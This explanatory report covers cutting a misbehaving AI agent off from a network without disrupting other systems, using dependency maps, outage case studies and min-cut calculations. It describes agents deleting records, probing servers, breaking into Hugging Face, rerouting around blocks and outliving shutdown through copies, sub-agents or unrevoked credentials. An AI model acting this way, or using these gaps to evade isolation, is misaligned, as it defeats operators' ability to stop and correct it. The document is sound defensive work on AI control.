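# Cutting Off an AI's Network Access Without Disabling the Systems Around It

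## What it means to cut an AI off from a network

Network isolation is an old technique in computer security. When a machine on a company's network behaves strangely, staff cut its connections to other machines so that the problem cannot spread, and they often leave it running so that they can study it. Applying the technique to an AI system is a newer problem. Organisations now connect AI models to email, customer records and payment systems. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six national cyber agencies wrote together, such systems also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

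These AI systems share networks with many systems that have nothing to do with AI. If one of the AI systems misbehaves, for example by deleting records outside its task or probing servers its operators never meant it to reach, can the operators cut its network connections and keep everything else working?

The question drew wide attention in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and members of the US Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. There are different types and levels of kill switch, as the German broadcaster DW noted, and what each one does depends on which part of the AI it acts on.

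### The parts of an AI component

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools and taking actions, rather than only answering questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command or open a record, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. So telling an agent to stop does little if its harness keeps carrying out requests.

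An *AI component* is the whole assembly, meaning the model together with the software, accounts and machines through which it acts on a network. An operator who wants to cut one off has to locate:

- the model weights, which are large files of numbers that determine how the model responds
- the machines that run the weights, usually servers with specialised chips (engineers call this work inference)
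- the harness
- the tools, such as a web browser, a database connection or a *sandbox*, a walled-off environment where the agent can run code and edit files
- the credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access
- the stored memory, meaning logs, notes and documents that the agent draws on from one step to the next

Some agents can also start further agents to handle parts of a task, and each of these sub-agents has its own links.

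The parts of an AI system often sit on different machines, and different organisations may run them. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts and note that one workflow may combine a model, a retrieval system, outside tools and downstream services, each maintained separately. The logs that a supervisor needs may also belong to someone else.

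Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* shows how this separation comes about in a service the company sells that runs agents for customers. In the first version, the harness, the sandbox and the log of the agent's work shared one container, a packaged environment that runs as a unit, so stopping the container would have stopped all three. The engineers then moved the harness out, and it now calls the sandbox over a connection, as it calls any other tool. They moved the log to separate storage and put many of the credentials in a vault. A proxy (a go-between program) fetches those credentials when the agent calls an outside service, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds them. A customer can keep the sandbox and data in its own private cloud while the harness runs at Anthropic.

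This design made credential theft less likely and cut the typical wait for the model's first output by roughly 60%. But it also recovers from failures, so an operator who kills one machine in a system like this may only trigger its recovery. If a sandbox container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model tries again, a fresh container can start from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. Anthropic built these features to survive crashes, and they don't show how well it can end a session on purpose.

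An AI can therefore rarely be cut off at a single point. A-Team Insight, a financial-technology publication, makes the same point about legal orders, noting that a domestic shutdown order may reach one site while the control software, the model or the backup environment is in another country. The closest thing to an exception is the strictest of four levels of network restriction in interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which Turner describes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The levels range from unrestricted access to no external network at all, with the model on local hardware. At the strictest level, the AI is disconnected from external networks from the start, but its operators give up most of what makes an agent useful for work that involves other systems.

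### The links between the parts

A *shared service* is one that both the AI and other systems use. Name lookup is the standard example. It turns a name, such as a website's, into the numerical address computers need, and very little on a network works without it. Login, storage and software updates are also shared services.

*Egress* is traffic that leaves a system or network. The NCSC advises operators to block it by default where they can and allow only connections on an approved list. If a list isn't precise enough, a proxy that interprets the particular service's traffic can control the connection instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

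The *management path* is the connection operators use to control and repair a system. It may run over the same cables as the AI's own traffic. A careless cut can then lock out the operators while the AI keeps running on the disconnected system.

Unlike these, a credential such as a key can often be used from any machine that can reach the service, so cutting one machine's connection doesn't stop someone from using a copy elsewhere.

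### From throttling to network shutdown

Operators have a range of measures, and they can combine them.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling: capping how fast or how much the AI can act | Bursts of activity, such as mass deletion or a flood of requests | The AI with all its links and permissions, at a slower pace |
| Removing one tool | Actions that need that tool | The AI and its other tools, including any that can produce the same effect |
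| Revoking credentials | Access to services that check whether the credential is still valid | The AI, and any access that needs no credential or that a service does not recheck |
| Isolation | Traffic between the AI component and other systems | The AI on its own machines, and whatever it has already set in motion elsewhere |
| Shutdown of the AI | The AI's own computation | Programs it has started on other machines, orders it has already sent, and other copies of the model |
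| Shutdown of the whole network | Traffic among all systems on that network | Individual machines, and links that bypass the network, such as a mobile connection |

Throttling gives operators more time to respond. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting resource use to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. But a limit does little against an agent that can do harm with a single command.

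Revoking an agent's authority may not cut it off completely. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents through contract and agency law, revocation can also invalidate the credentials of every sub-agent that derived its authority from the revoked agent. The agent may keep running, but other parties refuse to deal with it, though only once they know of the revocation or the credential has expired. The six agencies warn that some systems check permission only at start-up and rely on the stored answer, so they continue to allow access after permission has been withdrawn. Ending an agent's session also differs from removing its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reserves the term "de-provisioning" for permanent removal, and warns that an identity which has merely been revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other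 systems. One partial remedy is to issue credentials that expire automatically, as a security executive recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

*Isolation* cuts an AI component's links to other systems but may leave the AI running. *Shutdown* stops the AI itself, though a program it started on someone else's server may still be running. According to Turner, the NCSC advises that halting an agent may take more than stopping its process, and that operators should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and interrupt the connection between the agent and the machines that run its model. Once that connection is cut, the harness gets no new decisions from the model, though scripts already running can finish.

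Security vendors have started to sell these measures as separate functions. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product that CrowdStrike says can stop an agent from executing, prevent it from relaunching on chosen machines and bar it from the company network. Straiker, a competitor, says it can suspend single agents and withdraw particular tools. Treating relaunch as a separate problem seems right, because some agent systems readily restart their failed parts.

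The most extreme measures go beyond any one network. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes escalating measures for catastrophic cases, in which an AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. They start with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, continue with segmenting or shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and end with shutting down power and production. Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic collateral damage only at the last step, and only to prevent an existential outcome. A misbehaving office agent warrants only the first measures, monitoring and isolation.

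### Cutting too much and cutting too little

Operators can cut too much and disable harmless systems that people depend on. They can also cut too little and leave a *remaining path*, which is any route by which the AI, or something it has already started, can still affect other systems.

*Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN that reports the views of the security company Check Point, describes the harm from stopping too much. Shutting down an agent can leave a software migration half finished or a customer's request unanswered. If the stops come too readily, users look for ways around them, which makes the system less safe. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* illustrates the opposite error, stopping too little, with a hypothetical payment. An agent sends a payment instruction to another system before the operators stop the agent.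 The instruction may still go through, because connected services keep working through earlier orders after the operators' monitoring screen goes quiet.

If an AI used links that served nothing else, operators could cut it off by severing all of them, without disrupting other systems. When the AI shares links with other systems, operators may have to choose between disrupting those systems and leaving the AI connected. For example, an agent and a billing program might run on the same server and both reach the customer database over the server's only connection. Unplugging that connection would stop billing along with the agent, while leaving it in place would let the agent keep its access to the database.

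Credentials create the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against sharing one key among several agents, mainly because attackers can steal it. Operators also can't revoke a shared key for one agent without stopping the others that use it, including those doing useful work. Separate identities reduce the problem. If the agent and the billing program log in to the database under different names, the database can refuse the agent and still serve the billing program over the same cable.

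This finer kind of cut relies on software to tell the AI apart from other programs, and an agent that has obtained the billing program's password looks like the billing program. Operators also seldom know every route an AI has available. When they widen a cut to cover routes they merely suspect, they cut off more harmless services, and the better connected a service is, the more reason they have to suspect it. Reducing the risk of leaving the AI connected therefore tends to increase the risk of cutting off harmless services, though better separation beforehand can reduce both.

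Check Point researchers tested software that compares each action an agent plans with its original task and offers a safe alternative to a dangerous action instead of just blocking it. In their experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as outright blocking, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security mechanism. ETN notes that the results come from a research setting and do not measure a commercial product. The method also assumes that the agent's actions pass through the checking software, so it offers little help with an agent that has found another route.

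### Three settings

How hard it is to cut off an AI cleanly depends a good deal on where it runs. Suppose an agent works with email and records inside a company's network while its model runs at an outside provider. The company can't reach the model's weights, but it doesn't need to, because it controls the accounts, the internal network and usually the outgoing connection to the provider. The difficulty is mostly with shared services. Blocking the provider's address cuts the agent off from its model, but it also cuts off every other program in the company that uses that provider. In IT Brew, an executive at DigiCert, a digital security firm, advises companies to list all their agents, give each workload its own identity and limit access separately for each identity, which allows a narrower cut.

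A provider that serves one model to thousands of customers from several data centres can suspend a single account if one customer's agent misbehaves. But if the fault lies in the model, every running copy has it, and closing one data centre may only shift requests to the others. Even heavy rate limits or the removal of a tool will stop a business process built directly on that provider's model, the consultancy Gartner warns. Smaller firms are especially exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models, according to a security executive in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Hosting the model nearby does not protect customers from such disruption. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a note from a British industry body, points out that a technology company can still connect to a data centre in the UK and shut the service down remotely. The provider cannot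 use this remote access to stop copies of a model that run on machines it does not control.

The third case is an AI that helps control physical equipment, such as pumps, power lines or factory machinery. The computers that run this equipment are called *operational technology*. In an office, stopping is usually a safe default, and the six agencies advise operators to configure agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. But physical equipment may keep running after it stops receiving instructions. Suppose an AI adjusts the pump that fills a water tank. If operators cut the link between them, some pumps will switch off and others will hold their last setting, so the tank may run dry or overflow. The operators therefore need a *fallback mode*, a prepared way to run the service without the AI, usually at lower performance. This could be a simple automatic controller or a person at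 the panel. They also need to keep receiving the tank's level readings, which may travel over the same link as the AI's commands.

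## Mapping the AI's links and what a cut would break

If a tank's level readings travel over the same cable as an AI's pump commands, operators need to know that before they cut it. A *dependency map* records which systems use which others, and what happens to each when another becomes unavailable. Operators have to draw the map in advance because they may have only minutes to decide during an incident, and hardly anyone can reconstruct a company's network from memory that fast.

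### Drawing the map

Engineers usually draw the map as a graph, with a point for each system and an arrow for each link showing which way data or commands travel. If a database passes a schedule to a pump controller, the arrow runs from the database to the controller. Anyone who can change the database can influence the controller, and the controller may stop working properly if the database becomes unavailable. Operators can therefore use the graph to trace where an AI could do harm and to predict what a cut would break.

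The work starts with three lists:

- everything the AI component can reach, including systems it has permission to use but has never used
- every system, team or customer that relies on the AI's output
- every shared service that the AI uses, such as login or name lookup

Most of the information for this map is in configuration files, account permissions and firewall rules, and the people who run each system can fill in some of the rest. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes automating part of the job for financial institutions that run many AI agents. Software would scan each agent's configuration on a regular schedule and whenever someone changes it, and record the model, tools and upstream systems it declares. If an agent declares a dependency on a system missing from the inventory, a person would have to review the dependency before the agent can be approved.

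Declared lists of an AI's links go out of date because agents choose their tools as they work and people forget to record links. Operators therefore need to compare the lists with observed traffic. Network equipment can log which machines connected to which, and shared services can log which credential each request used. Credential logs matter most where an agent and an ordinary program share a machine, since operators often can't distinguish the two from network logs alone.

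Operators should compare the list of links with traffic logs from at least one full business cycle, because a week of logs can miss a month-end billing run. They add any unlisted link that carries traffic, but they should be slow to delete a listed link that carries none. It may be a backup that carries data only when the main line fails, or a link that the agent has a password for but has not used yet.

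No organisation can map everything its agents touch. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can act on the whole system. It can no longer do that once its agents work alongside those of other organisations under agreed rules, and on the open internet no central authority governs the agents. A company can map its own link to a supplier's agent but may be unable to see what that agent passes on, so the map should record the link as an exit with unknown consequences.

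The operators then rank the dependents by the harm of losing each one and by how long its users can wait. Keeping the two figures separate helps, because a short cut harms only those who can't wait. Losing billing for an hour would hardly matter, even though losing it for a month would be very costly.

For physical equipment, operators can sometimes calculate how long they have after a cut. Suppose a tank holds 3,000 cubic metres of water above its safety reserve and the town uses 500 cubic metres an hour. If the pumps stop, the water falls to the reserve level in six hours. If the pumps keep delivering 800 cubic metres an hour, the tank gains 300 an hour. With 900 cubic metres of free space, it overflows after three hours. The time available depends on what the pumps do when commands stop arriving, so the map should record that too.

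### An example network

A small water utility might use an AI agent to schedule its pumps to run when electricity is cheap. The agent has links to three other systems. It writes its schedule to a shared data store, can send urgent changes straight to a pump-control gateway, and requests new versions of its tools from a shared update service. The store passes the schedule to the gateway and gives the update service a list of the utility's machines and the software each should run. The gateway commands the pumps, and the update service fetches software from the internet.

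| System | Where its links lead | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Pump-scheduling agent | Data store, gateway, update service | Planners, who would otherwise write the schedule by hand |
| Shared data store | Gateway, update service | Both of those systems, billing staff, and engineers who look for leaks |
| Pump-control gateway | Pumps | Control-room staff, and through them households, a hospital and the fire service |
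| Shared update service | Internet | IT staff, and every server and control-room computer that needs security fixes |

If the agent misbehaves, the utility needs a cut to stop two actions, called the *protected effects*: a harmful pump command and an unwanted internet request. The agent can reach the pumps directly through the gateway, or it can put a bad schedule in the store for the gateway to collect. It can reach the internet through the update service, or by altering the list that the store supplies to that service. If an operator cuts only the agent's direct links to the gateway and the update service, the agent can still cause both protected effects through the store.

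Some of these systems can be down longer than others before people are harmed. Planners can write tomorrow's schedule themselves, so the utility can lose the agent for days with little harm beyond a higher electricity bill. Most computers can also wait a few days for updates, unless someone is exploiting a flaw that an update would fix. Without the gateway, the utility has only the few hours of water in the tanks, unless staff can run the pumps by hand. The store is harder to rank because its billing users can wait, but the gateway needs it for the next schedule.

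### How a cut becomes a cascade

Suppose the agent starts writing erratic schedules. The operators don't know which links it is using, so they disconnect the entire data store. A *cascade*, in which a failure spreads from one system to those that depend on it, could then develop as follows.

The gateway stops receiving schedules, but nothing changes at first because it still has today's. When that schedule runs out at midnight, the gateway may halt the pumps or repeat the old instructions, depending on its design. Repeating them can be more dangerous, because the pumps appear to work normally while demand has changed.

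Meanwhile, every program that uses the store gets no answer and tries again. One program's retries are harmless, but retries multiply when programs call each other in a chain. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer tries four times, one request at the top can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts at the bottom. The extra attempts can overload services that the operators never touched, such as name lookup or login. Programmers can limit the damage by making programs wait longer after each failure, vary the wait at random and eventually give up.

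Then someone restarts the gateway to try to clear the fault. When it starts, the gateway checks with the update service that its software is approved. The update service can't confirm this without the list in the store, so the gateway doesn't run. Engineers call this *failing closed*. It is a sensible rule for a security check, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by disconnecting it, but here it stops the pump controller, when before the restart the schedule was only late.

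The engineers now try to log in remotely to override the check. If their accounts are in the disconnected store, or their connection runs through the same network switch, they have lost the management path as well, and somebody has to drive to the pumping station.

Every system involved followed a reasonable rule. The operators also failed to contain the agent, because disconnecting the store left the agent's direct links in place. It could send commands to the gateway until the gateway went down, and it can still ask the update service to fetch things from the internet.

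### Four outages

The four outages below show how such failures develop on real networks, though none involved isolating an AI. They are better evidence about the harm of cutting too much than about the risk of cutting too little, because a broken router doesn't look for another way out, as an AI might.

On 7 May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, found that criminals had attacked its business computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The staff shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in little more than an hour. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company did this to keep the malware from reaching the computers that control the pipeline. Investigators later reported no sign that the malware had reached those computers. The pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East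 Coast, stayed closed for five days while filling stations ran out of fuel.

Colonial shut down its pipeline because it couldn't rule out a path from the business network to the control network. Operators who suspect that an AI has crossed from an office network into operational technology would face the same doubt, and a tested map could give them grounds for a narrower cut. But a map might not have been enough for Colonial. Press reports at the time said the attack had also affected billing, which the pipeline may have needed to keep operating.

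Facebook accidentally isolated its entire network on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to measure the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug. Facebook's name-lookup servers then made the outage worse. They stop announcing their location to the internet when they can't reach the data centres, which normally steers users from a failed site to a healthy one. This time the servers at every site stopped at once, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable to billions of users for about six hours.

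The engineers couldn't fix it remotely. According to the company's account, both the normal remote connection and the separate emergency one were down, and the loss of name lookup had disabled many of the internal tools for investigating outages. Staff had to travel to the data centres, where the physical security slowed them down. Many of the servers were still running, and an AI on machines like these could have kept running too. This is a good reason to mark the management path on the map and check that it really is separate.

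The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, was also an accident. On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated programs that maintain the address records for a database service interfered with each other and left the service's name without an address in the company's Northern Virginia region. The database still worked, but new connections to it failed. Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, counted more than 1,000 affected companies.

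Engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but recovery took about 14 hours. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers keeps a lease on each one and needs the database to renew it. Many leases had lapsed by the time the database returned, and the software tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Amazon's support site also turned away legitimate users. Its designers had set it to skip a certain account check if the check failed to respond, but the check responded with invalid answers.

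For someone planning to isolate an AI, the gap between two and a half hours and 14 hours is probably the most useful number here. If the cut takes a shared service away from other systems, those systems may stay down long after the operators reconnect it, so a half-hour cut could still harm a system that can tolerate an hour of downtime.

The failure at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 November 2026 combined an accident with two deliberate responses. It started at a remote communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router, a device that directs traffic between networks. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that the technician didn't know the main fibre-optic line had a fault. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford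 as saying that when the router failed to configure itself, the technician "ultimately forced it through". A flood of messages then spread across the network from a backup copper line.

Older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. Backups didn't prevent this, because the trouble affected both primary and backup lines, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A dependency map should not count two lines as independent if they carry the same surge of traffic.

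The cause is still in dispute. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre made worse. Both explanations could be partly right. Bedford's explanation rests on a preliminary analysis, and the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation on 2 December, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

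The FAA responded by stopping departures across the country from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Travel Noire, citing Reuters, reports more than 18,000 cancellations and 1.5 million affected passengers over the three days. The stop was a precaution, and the network never failed completely. Controllers used the remaining radio and radar to land nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

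L3Harris's response was much narrower. It blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed about three weeks earlier was also malfunctioning, and the network stabilised. Technicians then switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. The traffic block comes closest of the actions in these four cases to a *selective cut*, which severs only the links needed to stop the harm.

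But the contractor took several hours to pinpoint the source, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026), so much of the outage was spent finding where to cut. Blocking El Dorado alone might also have left Amarillo flooding the network. Operators with a misbehaving agent could lose time in the same way if their map doesn't show where its traffic enters the network, or if a second copy is running elsewhere. Their search could also be harder, because an agent may change its route when it is blocked.

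The outage started rumours about AI. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology contact of his suspected superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) reports that officials found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI involvement.

### Models of spreading failure

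The best-known mathematical result on cascades comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010). Its motivating example was a 2003 blackout in Italy, in which failing power stations disabled communication equipment, and the loss of that equipment shut down more power stations.

Their model has two networks of equal size. Each node is paired with one node in the other network, and if either fails, so does its partner. The researchers remove some nodes of the first network at random, which makes their partners in the second network fail. The second network then breaks into pieces, and only nodes in its largest connected piece keep working. The other nodes fail, along with their partners in the first network, which breaks up further. This continues until no more nodes fail.

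For networks with randomly placed links, the outcome follows from one equation:

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, k is the average number of links per node within each network, and P is the share still working at the end. The term in brackets is the chance that a node connects to the largest working piece of its network. The equation squares this term because both the node and its partner have to be connected. For a single network, the term is not squared.

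The square makes paired networks much more fragile than a single one. With four links per node on average, a single network keeps a large connected piece until about 75% of its nodes are gone, while the paired networks collapse once about 39% are gone. A single network shrinks gradually, but at their collapse point the paired networks drop suddenly from about 31% of nodes working to almost none. Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random failures, but in the paired model a wide spread between hubs and sparsely linked nodes makes collapse more likely.

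These figures depend on strong assumptions. The networks are very large, and every node has exactly one partner and fails instantly without it. Nothing has a backup, no operator intervenes, and the model omits the load on each link. *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compares models of this kind with more detailed ones of power and communication systems. In most of the detailed models, tighter coupling made the combined system less vulnerable, because communication helps operators control the power grid during a failure.

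So a water utility can't use the 39% figure to decide how much it can safely disconnect. The model is more useful as a reason to check the map for loops, where two systems depend on each other. If the login service needs name lookup to start, and staff need to log in before they can repair name lookup, losing either one can leave both down. A fallback mode breaks the loop by letting one run without the other.

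Narayanan and Nagaraj's model is closer to the situation of a company with many AI agents. It is a computer simulation that used synthetic data and ran no language model. They invented an inventory of 17 agents for a financial firm, joined by 15 links, and forced the agent that manages trades to fail its safety test. Their rule stops every agent downstream of a failed one, however many links away. It stopped six other agents, and the remaining ten kept running. One of the six, which sends alerts when trading limits are breached, still had a healthy source for one of its two inputs, but the rule stopped it anyway.

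The paper proves that its rule always stops exactly the agents downstream of the failure, so the split between six and ten follows from how the links were drawn and doesn't measure how real agents fail. The method is still useful for comparing failures in advance. Under the same rule and links, a failure of the credit-decision agent would stop four others, the capital-reporting agent three, and the portfolio-risk agent four. An operator could work this out for every agent in an afternoon and see which one most needs a fallback.

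The simulation leaves out retries and lost management paths. Its links represent only agents using one another, so a shared login service wouldn't appear. It also assumes that anything downstream has to stop. At the water utility that would stop everything, because the agent's output reaches the store, the gateway, the update service and the pumps. To keep the water running, the utility has to cut particular links instead.

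## Choosing which links to cut

Seven links lie between the water utility's agent and the two protected effects, a harmful pump command and an unwanted internet request. The operators can cut any combination of these links, giving 2⁷ = 128 options. Some options leave the agent a route to the pumps or the internet, and others stop services without making anyone safer. The operators need the *minimum cut*, the least disruptive set of links whose removal separates the agent from both protected effects.

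### Pricing the links

The calculation needs a source, a target and a price for each link. The source is the AI component, and the target is the protected effect. If there are two protected effects, the operators add an extra point to the map, join both effects to it with links that nobody can cut, and use that point as the target. A link's price is the value of the service the utility would lose in an hour if it cut only that link. The prices below are illustrative, in thousands of dollars.

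| Link | Price per hour | What the utility would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to data store | 5 | New schedules, and demand forecasts that the leak engineers use |
| Agent to gateway | 2 | Urgent changes when demand or the electricity price jumps |
| Agent to update service | 1 | New versions of the agent's tools |
| Store to gateway | 1 | Automatic delivery of the schedule, which staff would have to type in |
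| Store to update service | 1 | A current list of the utility's machines |
| Gateway to pumps | 9 | Remote control of every pump |
| Update service to internet | 6 | Security fixes for every server and control-room computer |

Operators can't express every loss in dollars. If the pumps supply a hospital, the utility may refuse to cut the gateway's link to them at any price. The operators can give that link an infinite price so that no minimum cut will include it. They can do the same for a link they have no practical way to cut. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which works out minimal cuts for attacks through AI agents, warns that some mathematical cuts are harder to enforce than others.

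### The cheapest cut at the water utility

Cutting only the agent's two direct links costs 3, but it leaves open the two routes through the store described earlier.

A complete cut divides the map into two sides, one with the agent and one with the protected effects. The store, the gateway and the update service can each fall on either side, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to divide it. One of the eight only adds an unnecessary link to a lower-weight cut. The table lists the incomplete cut, which has a weight of 3, followed by the other seven.

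| Links severed | Cost per hour | Works if the store's data is sound | Works if the store holds bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to gateway and update service | 3 | No | No |
| Agent to gateway and update service; store to gateway and update service | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent to store, gateway and update service | 8 | Yes | No |
| Agent to gateway; store to gateway; update service to internet | 9 | Yes | Yes |
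| Agent to update service; store to update service; gateway to pumps | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent to store and gateway; update service to internet | 13 | Yes | No |
| Agent to store and update service; gateway to pumps | 15 | Yes | No |
| Gateway to pumps; update service to internet | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 5. It severs both of the agent's direct links and both links out of the store, but leaves the agent connected to the store. The links out of the store don't touch the agent, so an operator who looked only at the agent's own connections would miss this cut.

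Cutting all the agent's links costs 8 and may come too late. If the agent wrote a bad schedule to the store before the operators acted, the store will still pass it to the gateway. The store is then effectively part of the source, so the operators should put it on the agent's side of the map and solve the problem again. The cut that costs 5 already has the store on that side, so it still works.

This result depends on the weights, and the weight of 5 for the agent's link to the store is doubtful. If the agent is writing erratic schedules, its forecasts may not be worth much either. If that link's weight is below 2, cutting all the agent's links has the lowest total weight. At a weight of 1, for example, the total would be 4, which is 1 less than the total for the cut that works whether or not the store's data is sound. The operators should probably still choose the cut with the higher total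 unless they are sure that the data is sound.

The minimum cut also protects only the effects on the operators' list. At the utility, the agent can still write to the store, and the leak engineers can still read what it writes. If a false forecast could send a repair crew to dig up the wrong street, the operators should add the engineers' work to the protected effects, which may change the minimum cut.

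### How to know that no cheaper cut exists

Operators can compare eight cuts by hand. But with 50 systems between the agent and the protected effects, there would be 2⁵⁰ ways to divide the map, more than a thousand trillion. The *max-flow min-cut theorem* provides a faster method and a way to prove that no other cut would be less disruptive.

To see how the proof works, suppose the operators list the agent's routes and assign an amount to each one. The only rule is that the amounts on all the routes through a link can't add up to more than its price. At the utility they could choose:

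- 2 for agent to gateway to pumps
- 1 for agent to update service to internet
- 1 for agent to store to gateway to pumps
- 1 for agent to store to update service to internet

These amounts add up to 5. A complete cut has to sever every route, and each severed link costs at least as much as the total of the amounts that run through it, so every complete cut costs at least 5. The operators have found one that costs exactly 5, so they can stop looking for a lower-cost cut.

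Mathematicians call such an assignment a *flow* and treat the prices as capacities. Write c(u, v) for the price of the link from system u to system v, and f(u, v) for the flow on it. A flow has to satisfy 0 ≤ f(u, v) ≤ c(u, v) on every link, and as much must leave each system as enters it, except at the source s and the target. A cut divides the systems into a set S that contains the source and a set T that contains the target. The theorem states that

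largest possible value of Σ f(s, v) = smallest possible value of Σ c(u, v), with u in S and v in T

The sum on the left is the total flow out of the source, assuming no link leads back into it. The sum on the right is the total weight of the links from S to T. Links from T to S don't count, because they lead towards the agent.

A computer can find the maximum flow and the minimum cut together. It starts with no flow, finds a route with spare capacity, and sends as much along it as the route will take. It repeats this, reducing earlier flows where that allows a larger total, until no route has spare capacity. The systems it can still reach from the source then make up S. At the utility, the flow of 5 uses only 2 of the 5 units of capacity between the agent and the store, so the store is in S with the agent. The four links from these two systems to the rest of the network are full, and they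 form the minimum cut.

Ford and Fulkerson (1954) proved the theorem in *Notes on Linear Programming* at RAND, an American research organisation. A military question had prompted the work. According to Schrijver's *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* (2002), Harris and Ross, also at RAND, wrote a secret report in 1955, declassified by the Pentagon in 1999, on how the US Air Force could cut the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Their map had 105 links. They found a flow of 163,000 tons and a cut with the same capacity, so they knew that no larger flow or smaller cut was possible.

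### What breaks the method

Harris and Ross also warned about incomplete maps. Most railway specialists, they wrote, treated a network as a collection of through lines. If an air force disabled every through line, trains might still get through by combining parts of other lines. Operators make a similar mistake when they cut only an agent's direct links, because the agent may still have indirect routes through other systems.

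Leaving a link off the map does more damage than misjudging how much disruption a cut would cause. If the utility misjudges the disruption, it interrupts services more than necessary, but the cut still works. But suppose a technician once gave the agent a login to a pump manufacturer's maintenance website, and nobody wrote it down. The agent can then still reach the pumps through the website, and the calculation misses this route because it covers only the links on the map. Operators can reduce the risk by adding links that they merely suspect. If no known service uses a suspected link, cutting it causes almost no disruption. The choice is harder when many people need the suspected link.

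The second difficulty is that the cost of cutting several links together may differ from the sum of their prices. Cutting the store's links to the gateway and the update service is priced at 1 + 1 = 2. But in the cascade described earlier, losing both links kept the gateway from restarting. If that happens here, the two cuts together deprive the utility of remote control of the pumps, worth 9 an hour. The supposed minimum cut then costs 12, and with bad data in the store the option priced at 9 becomes the cheapest. The operators could avoid this by keeping a copy of the store's machine list on the update service, or by telling staff not to restart the gateway.

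Joint costs can also be lower than the sum, since two links may serve the same users, and cutting both disrupts those users only once. Yang, Trajanovski and Kuipers (2015), in *Optimization Problems in Correlated Networks*, give an example in which two links cost 6 and 10 separately but 11 together. They prove that finding a minimum cut is *NP-hard* when any links can affect each other's costs. No known method stays fast as NP-hard problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper does give a fast method for a restricted version in which only links that meet at the same system can affect each other's costs.

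Operators also rarely cut links one at a time. Suppose the store uses one account to send data to the gateway, the update service and the billing program, and operators can cut any of these links only by disabling the account. If billing is worth 4 an hour, disabling the account loses 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 an hour. Cutting the agent's two direct links as well brings the total loss to 9 an hour.

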